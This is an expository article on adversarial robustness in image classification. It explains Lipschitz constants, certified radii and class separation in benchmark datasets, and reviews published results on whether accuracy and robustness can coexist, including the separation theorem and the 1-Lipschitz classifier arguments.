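# Separation of image classes and the existence of accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers

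## Lipschitz constants, certified radii and the distance between classes

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. Neural networks do this very accurately on standard test sets, but a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make them return a wrong label. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a recent tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by solving a minimization problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example".

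Some researchers argue that image classifiers need not be vulnerable to attacks that make small changes to an image. In benchmark collections such as MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), images with different labels are further apart than the distance an attacker moves an image. A function therefore exists that labels all these images correctly and changes too slowly for such an attack to flip any label. Researchers disagree about how much the existence of this function implies about the networks people can build.

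The disagreement matters because adversarial training, the usual defence, lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The training algorithm searches around each image for the worst perturbation of a fixed size, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the perturbed image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared this with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Ordinary training gave 93.81% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% when an attacker could shift every pixel value by about 3% of its range. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 43.51% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 83.51%.

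Six years later, robustness still usually lowers accuracy, though perhaps by less than before. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones, and its robust CIFAR-10 models reach 82–94% accuracy on unaltered images and 27–64% under a standard battery of attacks. The accuracy loss remains substantial even when the ordinary model has the same architecture. The one exception is a CIFAR-10 track that uses a different measure of perturbation size, where some robust models match or beat the ordinary reference.

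### Distance and slope

A norm measures the size of a change to an image, and two norms recur in this literature. For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it changes from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.9). The first pixel's brightness has changed by 0.3 and the second's by 0.4. The ℓ2 norm of the change is its straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel, here 0.4.

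A perturbation radius needs to be quoted with its norm, because the same change to an image can have very different sizes in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly use an ℓ∞ radius ε of 8/255, which allows every value in the image to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so changing all of them by that much makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. A common radius for ℓ2 experiments on the same images is 36/255, or about 0.14.

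The Lipschitz constant of a function f, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − z‖

for every pair of inputs x and z. It caps how steeply the output can change. Suppose the score of the two-pixel image is just the sum of its pixels. The change above raises that score by 0.7. In ℓ2 the sum has Lipschitz constant √2, and √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.707, so this change comes close to the steepest possible. In ℓ∞ the constant is 2, and the cap is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The same function therefore has different constants in different norms. Dividing it by its constant gives a function whose output changes no faster than its input, and such a function is 1-Lipschitz.

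The Lipschitz condition applies to a classifier's scores, not to its labels. At the decision boundary, where the top two scores tie, the label jumps from "cat" to "dog", for example, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. A "1-Lipschitz classifier" therefore means a classifier that uses a score function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and predicts from the highest score or the sign. The bound must hold for all pairs of inputs, including inputs that don't resemble real images, whereas a locally Lipschitz function has to satisfy it only within a stated radius of each data point.

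### From a score to a certified radius

Knowing the Lipschitz constant turns a score into a guarantee. Consider a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, that returns the sign of a single 1-Lipschitz score f. Let f(x) be positive, and let an attacker add a perturbation δ to x. The score can fall by no more than the size of the perturbation, so

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ < f(x). The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative scores. So the label cannot change within the certified radius |f(x)| of x. Computing this radius takes one evaluation of f and no search through possible attacks. For a score with Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is |f(x)|/L.

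The certified radius |f(x)| is only a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest input with the other label, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss*. Dividing f by ten, for instance, leaves every label unchanged and the score still 1-Lipschitz, but anyone who knows only that the new score's constant is at most 1 will certify a tenth of the old radius. The bound is exact for the signed distance function, whose value at x is the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other.

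With more than two classes, the relevant quantity is the margin, which is the top score minus the second-highest score. In the binary case, the margin is |f(x)|. An attacker tries to lower the top score and raise a rival score, and how far both can move depends on how the Lipschitz bound applies to the scores.

If the whole list of scores is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, a perturbation δ that lowers the top score by a and raises another by b must satisfy a² + b² ≤ ‖δ‖². The margin between the two scores then shrinks by a + b, which is at most √2 · ‖δ‖, with the maximum at a = b. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result for a general constant L, with radius margin/(√2 · L).

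If instead each score is 1-Lipschitz separately, the top score can fall by ‖δ‖ while the rival rises by ‖δ‖. The margin can then shrink by 2‖δ‖, so the certified radius is half the margin. A margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of about 0.42 under the shared bound and 0.3 under the separate one. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) covers both cases with one formula. For a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓp norm, the certified radius is the margin times 2^(1/p)/2, a factor of 1/√2 in ℓ2 and 1/2 in ℓ∞.

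A large margin guarantees little unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues examined an ordinary 56-layer network that had a margin of 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image. Moving the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

Ordinary networks usually have Lipschitz constants, but computing them exactly is intractable, and the easily computed estimate, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too high. For one small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median ℓ2 radius of only 0.012, although the perturbations that fooled it had a median size of 0.97. When they trained the network for large margins relative to its Lipschitz bound, the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

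### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, which is not the same as correct. A classifier that is confidently wrong about an image can come with a certificate that it will stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The measures of success therefore combine the two properties:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.
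- Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation up to ε. Yang and colleagues call this astuteness.
- Certified robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

Robust accuracy usually can't be computed directly for a large network, because that would mean checking infinitely many perturbations. Certified robust accuracy gives a lower bound, and accuracy against a particular attack gives an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed. The "robust accuracy" figures in most benchmarks, including those from *VanillaBench*, are upper bounds of this kind. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports both bounds for an early 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 perturbations. The network's clean accuracy was 72.16%. A gradient-based attack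 left 64.12% of the test images correctly labelled, and the margins certified 58.26% at a radius of 36/255, so the true robust accuracy at that radius was between 58.26% and 64.12%.

### How far apart the classes lie

The separation distance s is the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. If an attacker can move any input by up to ε, a robust classifier must keep the label fixed within a ball of radius ε around each input. Balls around inputs with different labels must not overlap, which limits ε to s/2. A dataset is r-separated when s is at least 2r.

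Definitions of separation differ by a factor of two. Yang and colleagues define r-separation as above, with a distance of at least 2r. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) requires a distance strictly greater than 2r, which rarely makes a difference. But Béthune and colleagues call two classes ε-separated when the distance between them exceeds ε. The closest differently labelled pair of CIFAR-10 training images is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, which one paper reports as 0.212 and another as r = 0.106. The right comparison for an attacker with ε = 0.031 is with 0.106, which is about 3.4 times as large. Comparing ε with the full distance overstates this margin by a factor of two.

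In the simplest example, one class is the point 0 on the real line and the other is the point 1, so s = 1 and r = 1/2. The score f(x) = x − 1/2 is 1-Lipschitz, negative at 0 and positive at 1. Its absolute value is 1/2 at both points, so both have a certified radius of 1/2.

No classifier of any kind can have a radius greater than 1/2 at both 0 and 1. If the label stayed fixed to a distance greater than 1/2 around each point, the midpoint would lie inside both regions and would need two labels. Moving the boundary to 0.7 gives the point 0 a radius of 0.7 and the point 1 a radius of 0.3, but the two radii can never add up to more than 1. The same midpoint argument works for any two images with different labels, which is why r-separation is necessary for perfect robustness at radius r.

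### The separation argument in four steps

Whether r-separation is also sufficient, and sufficient for what, depends on a chain of claims that writers on the subject often run together. They are:

1. **Measured distance.** Images with different labels in the dataset lie at least s apart, and s is greater than 2ε.
2. **Existence of a smooth function.** Some 1-Lipschitz score therefore labels all of those images correctly with a certified radius of at least s/2. (For two classes, half the difference between the distances to each class will do.)
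3. **Realization by a network.** A neural network of a usable kind and size computes such a score, or comes close enough to it.
4. **Discovery by training.** Training on the available images finds that network, and it labels new images correctly and robustly too.

Step 1 is an observation about a finite collection of images, and step 2 is a theorem. The theorem carries over to new images only if they keep the same distance from the other classes. Whether they do depends largely on how well the collection represents its support, the full set of images that the source could produce.

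Step 3 does not follow from step 2 either, as Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 for ℓ∞ perturbations of inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Any two different inputs of this kind are exactly 1 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz function with certified radius 1/2 always exists. Standard networks, however, are built from linear layers and one-input activation functions. If every layer is held to a Lipschitz constant of 1, then even for a rule as simple as the logical AND of d coordinates, there are datasets on which no such network, whatever its size, can certify a radius above 1/(2d). For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, this limit is about 0.0006.

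Other architectures avoid this obstacle. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that a two-layer network whose units compute ℓ∞ distances can certify every image in an r-separated dataset at radius r. Their construction needs one hidden unit per image, and each unit stores its image. This settles step 3 for the stored images but leaves step 4 open, because storing images gives no reason to expect good labels on new ones. The same group's improved method for training networks of this family reached a certified robust accuracy of 40.06% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

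Researchers hold four views of the argument, which diverge at different steps. Yang and colleagues accept steps 1 to 3, conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle, and attribute the loss of accuracy at step 4 to current training methods. Béthune and colleagues also accept steps 1 to 3, reasoning that a 1-Lipschitz constraint limits the slope of the score and not the shape of the boundary. At step 4, they attribute much of the poor accuracy of such networks to badly chosen settings of the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes). Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that the two goals conflict in a simple setting where the classes overlap. This challenges step 1 as a claim about the classes themselves, regardless of the distances measured in a sample. Other researchers accept steps 1 and 2 but hold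 that robust classifiers need far more parameters or training data than accurate ones, so they doubt that steps 3 and 4 can succeed with networks and datasets of ordinary size.

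## The view that separated classes allow both accuracy and robustness

No classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust at radius ε if images with different labels lie less than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues asked whether any differently labelled images lie that close together in the datasets researchers use to test defences. A blog post about their work, UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness* (2020), gives the intuition that they should not, because cats look different from dogs and so pictures of the two should also be far apart in pixel values.

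### Measuring the separation

They used the ℓ∞ norm to measure class separation in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of the digits in house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet photographs, sorted into nine classes). The train-train separation is the smallest distance between any two training images with different labels. The test-train separation is the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label. They computed both with exact nearest-neighbour search, which, unlike faster approximate methods, can't miss a closer pair.

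| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Train-train separation | Test-train separation | Train-train separation ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

All eight measured separations exceed 2ε. Yang and colleagues describe the separation as 3 to 7 times the typical perturbation radius. That range is relative to ε rather than 2ε, and it excludes Restricted ImageNet, where the separation is 36 times ε.

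On CIFAR-10, the minimum distance of 0.212 equals 54 of the 255 brightness steps, so any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 steps in at least one of their 3,072 values. An attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps, so even if the attacker moved both images towards each other, at least 38 steps would still separate them at that value. On SVHN, the closest pair with different labels is only 24 steps apart, so an attack radius of 12 steps, instead of the usual 8, would be enough to close the gap.

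The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few images. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as "one" and once as "five", and another pair includes a noisy digit with an obviously wrong label. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the minimum distance to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear twice, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. Yang and colleagues excluded these and two very noisy images.

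Without these exclusions the separation of both datasets would be zero, because each contains identical images with different labels. No classifier can label both copies of such an image correctly. But the excluded images make up less than 0.01% of either training set, so they barely limit the accuracy a robust classifier could reach. The study also omits the distances between pairs of test images. This omission matters more, because two test images with different labels could be closer together than the distances in the table.

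### From separation to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is sufficient for perfect accuracy and perfect robustness together. Their theorem covers any number of classes, provided that inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For an input x and a class i, let dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of class i. The score for class i is

fᵢ(x) = dᵢ(x) / r,

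and the classifier predicts the class with the lowest score, which is simply the nearest class. (A minus sign in front of every score would restore the usual rule that the highest score wins.) The proof has three steps.

1. **Every score changes slowly.** Take two inputs x and x′, and let z be the member of class i nearest to x′. By the triangle inequality, going from x to z by way of x′ is at least as long as going straight there. So dᵢ(x) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + dᵢ(x′). The same holds with x and x′ exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most ‖x − x′‖. Dividing by r shows that each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
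2. **The correct class leads by at least 2.** Let x be a member of class y. Its distance to its own class is zero, so f_y(x) = 0. Its distance to any other class j is at least 2r, so fⱼ(x) ≥ 2.
3. **A perturbation of size r cannot reverse the order.** By step 1, moving x by at most r changes each score by at most 1. The correct score rises to at most 1, and every other score falls to at least 1.

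The correct class therefore still has the lowest score, except for a possible tie at a distance of exactly r. For example, if one class is the point 0 and the other is the point 1, the midpoint is equally far from both. The published proof omits this case. A tie cannot occur if the attacker's ε is smaller than r, because the correct score then stays below 1 and the others stay above it.

When the Lipschitz bound applies to each score separately, the certified radius is half the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Here half the margin is at least 1 and the constant is 1/r, so the radius is at least r, which agrees with this result. For two classes, a single score is enough. It is the distance to the negative class minus the distance to the positive class, all divided by 2r. Its sign gives the label, and its absolute value is at least 1 at every data point. The theorem gives only a local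 Lipschitz bound, around the data, although step 1 holds for any two inputs.

On CIFAR-10, s = 0.212, so r = 0.106. A training image of a cat has a cat score of 0 and a score of at least 0.212/0.106 = 2 for each of the nine other classes. An attacker with ε = 0.031 can change a score by at most 0.031/0.106, or about 0.29. The cat score can therefore rise to 0.29 and another class's score can fall to 1.71, but the cat score is still the lowest by a wide margin. The attacker would need a radius of at least 0.106 to make the two scores equal.

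This classifier has to store all its training images and compare each new image with every one of them. For CIFAR-10, that means storing 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, or about 154 million numbers. When Yang and colleagues submitted the work to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a reviewer objected that this was infeasible in practice, or contrary to policy where the data may not be kept. The researchers agreed that the classifier has limitations and said that they did not intend it for practical use. They needed it only to prove that accuracy and robustness do not intrinsically conflict when the data are separated. A classifier of any size is enough for that proof, so the objection does not affect the theorem. However, the theorem alone gives no reason to expect a compact network to be both accurate and robust.

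### Samples and supports

Classifying new images is a more serious difficulty. In the theorem, dᵢ(x) is the distance from x to the support of class i, the set of all images that could belong to the class. Nobody has that set, and if a programmer uses the training images instead, the same formula gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Yang and colleagues note that the two classifiers differ on any finite sample.

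Suppose that a test image of a cat is 0.30 from the nearest cat in the CIFAR-10 training set and 0.25 from the nearest dog. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels it a dog, even though the distance of 0.25 is consistent with the measured test-train separation of 0.220. The separation figures measure only the distance to the wrong classes, and an image that is far from those can be even farther from its own class.

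Applying the construction to the training and test images together would give a classifier that labels all of them correctly, with a radius set by the closest pair in the combined set. But building it would require the test labels, which a classifier is supposed to predict.

Yang and colleagues accept that they measured samples, whereas their theorem is about supports, so their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness for the whole distribution. They draw two weaker conclusions. First, the supports may come close to each other somewhere, but images in those regions must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. High accuracy and robustness on these test sets should therefore still be possible. Second, if the sampled images represent the supports, a robust and accurate classifier exists for the whole distribution too. They also argue that the classes overlap in the example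 where Tsipras and colleagues proved a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but not in real image datasets.

The reviewer who objected to the stored images also doubted that separation occurs outside benchmarks, because most real-world data are uncurated. Lighting and lenses vary, and other things partly hide the object of interest. The researchers answered that the reviewer had confused r-separation with tight clustering. Images within a class can differ greatly, as long as none comes within 2r of an image from another class. Dimming a photograph of a turtle changes its pixels a lot but doesn't turn it into a photograph of a fish. To illustrate, the researchers moved an image of a turtle from Restricted ImageNet towards one of a fish by twice the perturbation radius, and it still looked much more like a turtle than a fish.

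They are right about the definition, and variety within a class is not evidence against separation. But the researchers measured only the four benchmarks, so their results don't show whether uncurated photographs are separated. For datasets with more overlap, the researchers suggested adversarial pruning, which deletes training examples until the remaining classes are r-separated, and acknowledged that this reduces accuracy somewhat. They also warned that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security, and that small pixel changes are only a small part of what an attacker could do.

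### Networks trained with the test images

The existence of a distance-based classifier leaves open whether a standard neural network can represent anything similar. To find out, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary architectures with access to the test images and their labels. They used robust self-training, which minimizes a weighted sum of the error on unaltered images and the error on perturbed ones. (The original version of this method also uses unlabelled images, which they left out.)

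The CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031. The SVHN network reached 100.00% and 99.90% at the same radius, and the MNIST network 99.99% and 99.98% at ε = 0.1. So standard networks of ordinary size can fit a function that labels almost all of these images correctly, even under attack. This is direct evidence for the third step of the separation argument, that a network can realize such a function, at least for these collections of images.

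Networks trained with the test images included only have to fit labels already supplied, and they can do this without learning anything that would help with an unseen photograph. Their results are therefore not evidence that training can find a function that is both accurate and robust without seeing the test images. Yang and colleagues say that these networks had an unfair advantage. They also trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture by robust self-training on the training images alone, with a different optimizer, and that network reached 83.87% clean accuracy and 41.75% under attack.

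The percentages under attack are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a different attack might lower them. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell from 71.28% under the standard attacks to 64.20% when perturbations made against a related model were added. Accuracy close to 100% under attack makes it plausible that the networks trained on test images are robust at nearly every image, but nobody has proved it.

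### Why ordinary training falls short

If suitable networks exist, the training methods could be at fault. Yang and colleagues considered that the methods might fail to make the network smooth around the data, or might produce smooth networks that generalize poorly, doing much better on training images than on new ones.

They compared ordinary ("natural") training with several methods meant to improve robustness, including adversarial training and TRADES. TRADES minimizes the error on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered image and on a perturbed copy. A parameter β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β pushes the network to be smoother. The attack used ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the image by up to a fifth of ε in a direction that increases the error, then brings it back within ε of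 the original if necessary.

To estimate smoothness, they searched around each test image for the perturbation that changed the outputs most relative to its size, and averaged these ratios over the test set. The resulting "empirical Lipschitz constant" is useful for rough comparisons between methods, but it does not certify robustness because it is not an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. The search may miss steeper directions, and the average can hide individual images where the network is very steep. The constant also depends on the scale of the outputs, so multiplying every score by ten makes it ten times larger without changing any label.

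The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a large, 40-layer network at ε = 0.031. The last two columns are generalization gaps, in percentage points. Some rows use dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the units during training to make the network less likely to fit peculiarities of the training images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Gap, clean | Gap, under attack |
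|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| Adversarial training, dropout | 85.20 | 43.07 | 31.59 | 14.51 | 44.05 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 22.42 | 14.23 | 47.67 |
| TRADES, β = 3, dropout | 86.43 | 49.01 | 14.69 | 12.59 | 35.03 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 | 14.47 | 42.65 |
| TRADES, β = 6, dropout | 84.69 | 52.32 | 8.13 | 11.91 | 26.49 |

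#### Smoothness

The naturally trained network had by far the largest Lipschitz constant, about 426, and the attack succeeded against it on every test image. Adversarial training reduced the constant to about 26, and TRADES with β = 6 reduced it to about half that. The networks with the smallest constants were generally the most robust.

More smoothness did not always help, however. Raising β from 3 to 6 made the CIFAR-10 network smoother and more robust but slightly less accurate on unaltered images. On MNIST, the effect depended on network size. A small network with β = 6 was the smoothest the researchers trained with that architecture, but it reached only 97.54% clean accuracy and 93.68% accuracy under attack, compared with 99.26% and 96.60% with β = 1. Its accuracy on the training images also fell, so it was too constrained to fit them. A larger network with β = 6 reached 99.59% and 98.73%,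 both the best for its architecture.

Another reviewer pointed to cases that don't fit the pattern. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 gave an empirical constant of about 2,145 and 79.90% accuracy under attack. Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep changes in the training loss, gave a much lower constant of about 887 but only 62.14% accuracy under attack. Such exceptions are unsurprising because the constant depends on the scale of the outputs, but they make the correlation weak evidence that smoothness by itself produces robustness. In the meta-review, the area chair recommended accepting the paper by Yang and colleagues, noted the criticism of how they had implemented smoothness, and hoped that it would prompt work on alternatives.

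#### Generalization

The gaps are the more striking part of the results. The adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images, it managed 83.51% and 43.51%. So the method did produce a network that was accurate and fairly robust on the images it had trained on, and more than half of that robustness disappeared on new ones. (The natural network's gap under attack is zero only because the attack defeated it on training and test images alike.)

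Yang and colleagues found this odd because linear classifiers behave differently. When a linear classifier can separate the classes with a margin, limiting its Lipschitz constant widens that margin and usually improves performance on new data. With neural networks, the methods that imposed local smoothness appeared to worsen generalization. The researchers concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict because current training methods leave the classifier either too steep or too dependent on its training images.

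They tested whether dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, would help, and it clearly helped TRADES. On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, accuracy under attack rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, with no loss of clean accuracy. On SVHN with β = 3 and a dropout rate of 50%, accuracy under attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. Clean accuracy there was 94.10%, close to the 96.66% that natural training reached with dropout.

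The narrower gaps exaggerate dropout's benefit, because a gap also shrinks when a network does worse on its training images. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the gap under attack narrowed by about 16 points, but fewer than 4 of them came from better results on test images. The rest came from worse results on training images. For adversarial training, the gap narrowed by about 6 points even though accuracy under attack on test images fell slightly. Dropout also made the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network steeper, contrary to the paper's general statement that dropout reduced the Lipschitz constant for every method. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

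Rice, Wong and Kolter had already studied the same problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They tried several remedies, but not dropout. According to Yang and colleagues, only early stopping (ending training before the network overfits) helped to some degree. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers wanted a direct comparison between dropout and early stopping, but the paper by Yang and colleagues does not include one. Without it, it is hard to tell whether dropout does anything that early stopping would not.

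One of these reviewers also thought that ten steps of PGD was too weak an attack to measure robustness. Yang and colleagues had repeated the experiments with a stronger attack that targets each wrong label in turn. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered accuracy under attack from 43.51% to 42.11% for adversarial training and from 48.58% to 46.05% for TRADES with β = 6. The reviewer accepted this evaluation as strong enough.

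The stronger attack reduced robust accuracy more for local linear regularization, which had looked like a possible compromise between accuracy and robustness. This method encourages the training loss to be approximately linear near each image. It had 91.44% clean accuracy and 22.05% accuracy under PGD, and UCSD ML named combining its clean accuracy with the robustness of adversarial training or TRADES as the main task for future work. Under the stronger attack, its accuracy fell to 14.58%, so it was less robust than the PGD result suggested.

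The same reviewer found the discussion of generalization thin and lacking in theory. The researchers replied that a theory of how neural networks generalize under attack was a long-standing open problem, but the reviewer's opinion did not change. The experiments show that the loss occurs between training images and new ones, but they don't explain why robust training generalizes so much worse than ordinary training. A poor training algorithm could produce these gaps, as could a task that needs more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

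Later results on CIFAR-10 are compatible with either explanation. On RobustBench, which uses a stronger set of attacks than PGD, the 2019 version of TRADES has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. As of April 2026, the top entry had 93.68% and 73.71%. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, as one would expect if there were no fixed conflict between them. But the top entry is a much larger network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. *VanillaBench* also reports that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks still have clean accuracy an average of 5.85 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model.

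## The view that a 1-Lipschitz constraint costs no classification power

Yang and colleagues needed a score that changes slowly near the data. Béthune and colleagues make the stronger claim that a classifier can satisfy a Lipschitz bound of 1 between every pair of inputs and still have any decision boundary that an ordinary network can have. They describe the opposite belief as common. For example, they quote Huster, Chiang and Chadha, who wrote in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) that Lipschitz-based approaches "suffer from some representational limitations", which may keep them from performing better or handling more complicated problems.

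A 1-Lipschitz constraint does limit what a network can do in regression, where it has to output particular numbers. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) gives the example of f(x) = x². Its slope is 2x, which exceeds 1 when x > 1/2, so no 1-Lipschitz function can match it beyond that point. But a classifier only has to get the sign of its score right, or the order of its scores, and functions with very different slopes can have the same sign everywhere.

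### Dividing the scores

Let g be a trained network with Lipschitz constant L. Dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function, f = g/L. Division by a positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so f gives every image the same label as g, has the same accuracy, and is vulnerable to the same attacks. Every feed-forward network built from standard linear layers and activation functions has a finite Lipschitz constant, so each has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart with the same decision boundary.

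In practice, designers usually limit the constant of each layer, because the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. The same trick works layer by layer in a plain network with ReLU activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so halving its input halves its output. One can therefore divide each layer's weights by that layer's constant and shrink the biases (the fixed numbers each layer adds) to match. This divides every score by the product of the layers' constants, so the boundary doesn't move.

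Rescaling does not make a network more robust, however, because the certified radius depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant L, and rescaling divides both by the same number. Brau and colleagues examined a 56-layer network whose margin of 10.2 at one image vanished within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, a fall of about 146 per unit of distance. A margin can fall by at most √2 · L per unit, so L is at least 103. Rescaling this network to be 1-Lipschitz requires dividing its scores by at least 103, which leaves a margin of at most about 0.1 and a certified radius of at most 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 at the same image, but its certified radius was about 0.24.

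Ordinary training also inflates the scores. It usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero only if the scores of correctly labelled images grow without limit. Two images with different labels are a fixed distance apart, so if the gap between their scores grows without limit, the Lipschitz constant must too. Béthune and colleagues saw this growth begin on MNIST, where the largest layer constant of an ordinary network rose fivefold over 25 passes through the training data, while accuracy on held-out images stayed at around 99%. Such growth need not make a network less robust, since multiplying every score by five doesn't move the decision boundary.

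### A perfect score for separated classes

A useful 1-Lipschitz classifier must classify the data correctly and give it scores far from zero. Béthune and colleagues use the signed distance function to prove that a correct 1-Lipschitz classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. If the boundary is midway between the classes, the same function also guarantees each data point a robustness radius of at least half the distance between the classes.

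Let A and B be the supports of two classes, a distance s apart, and let the boundary consist of all points equally far from A and B. The score f(x) is the signed distance from x to this boundary, positive on A's side.

To see that f is 1-Lipschitz, take two inputs x and y. If they are on the same side of the boundary, their scores differ by the difference between their distances to the boundary, which is at most ‖x − y‖ by the triangle inequality. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line from x to y crosses the boundary at some point z, so the distance from x to the boundary is at most ‖x − z‖ and the distance from y is at most ‖z − y‖. The two scores have opposite signs, so they differ by the sum of these distances, which is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

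The score is also at least s/2 at every member of A. Let x be in A and let z be any point on the boundary. Since z is equally close to A and B, some member b of B is no further from z than x is. The distance from x to b is therefore at most 2‖x − z‖. That distance is also at least s, so ‖x − z‖ is at least s/2. By the same argument, the score is at most −s/2 at every member of B.

A 1-Lipschitz network only has to approximate f. If its score stays within δ of f, where δ is smaller than s/2, then the score is at least s/2 − δ on A and at most −(s/2 − δ) on B. Since s/2 − δ is positive, the network labels both classes perfectly, and it certifies a radius of s/2 − δ. For example, if the classes are the points 0 and 1, a network within 0.1 of x − 1/2 certifies a radius of 0.4 at both.

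Half the difference between the distances to the two classes would also give s/2 at the data, but the signed distance function gives larger certificates elsewhere. At x = −5 in the same example, the nearest input with the other label is 5.5 away. The signed distance function certifies the full 5.5, while half the difference certifies only (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5. No score with the same labels can certify more than the signed distance function at any input. But nobody can write this function down for real images, because the boundary is unknown.

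#### The hidden assumption of separation

Béthune and colleagues state a general proposition that covers any two-label classifier on a compact set of inputs, meaning one that is bounded and closed (it contains its own edges). If the inputs labelled +1 and the inputs labelled −1 each form a closed set, then a 1-Lipschitz score exists that assigns the same labels. The proposition does not mention separation.

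This condition already implies a gap between the two sets. If they came arbitrarily close to each other, some point would lie on the edge of both, and since each set contains its edge, that point would need two labels. The condition also rules out any classifier that assigns both labels within the full range of possible images. When a cat gradually changes into a dog, the label has to switch somewhere, and the image at the switch can belong to only one set, so the other set lacks part of its edge. The proposition therefore applies only to collections of inputs that already have a gap between the labels.

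For classes that touch or overlap, the researchers leave out a small region of inputs so that the rest satisfies the condition. They can make the region's probability as small as they like, so a 1-Lipschitz score can come arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any classifier could achieve. However, this does not preserve the guaranteed radius. If one class is every number below 1/2 and the other is every number above it, the score x − 1/2 labels them all correctly, but inputs close to 1/2 have certified radii close to zero.

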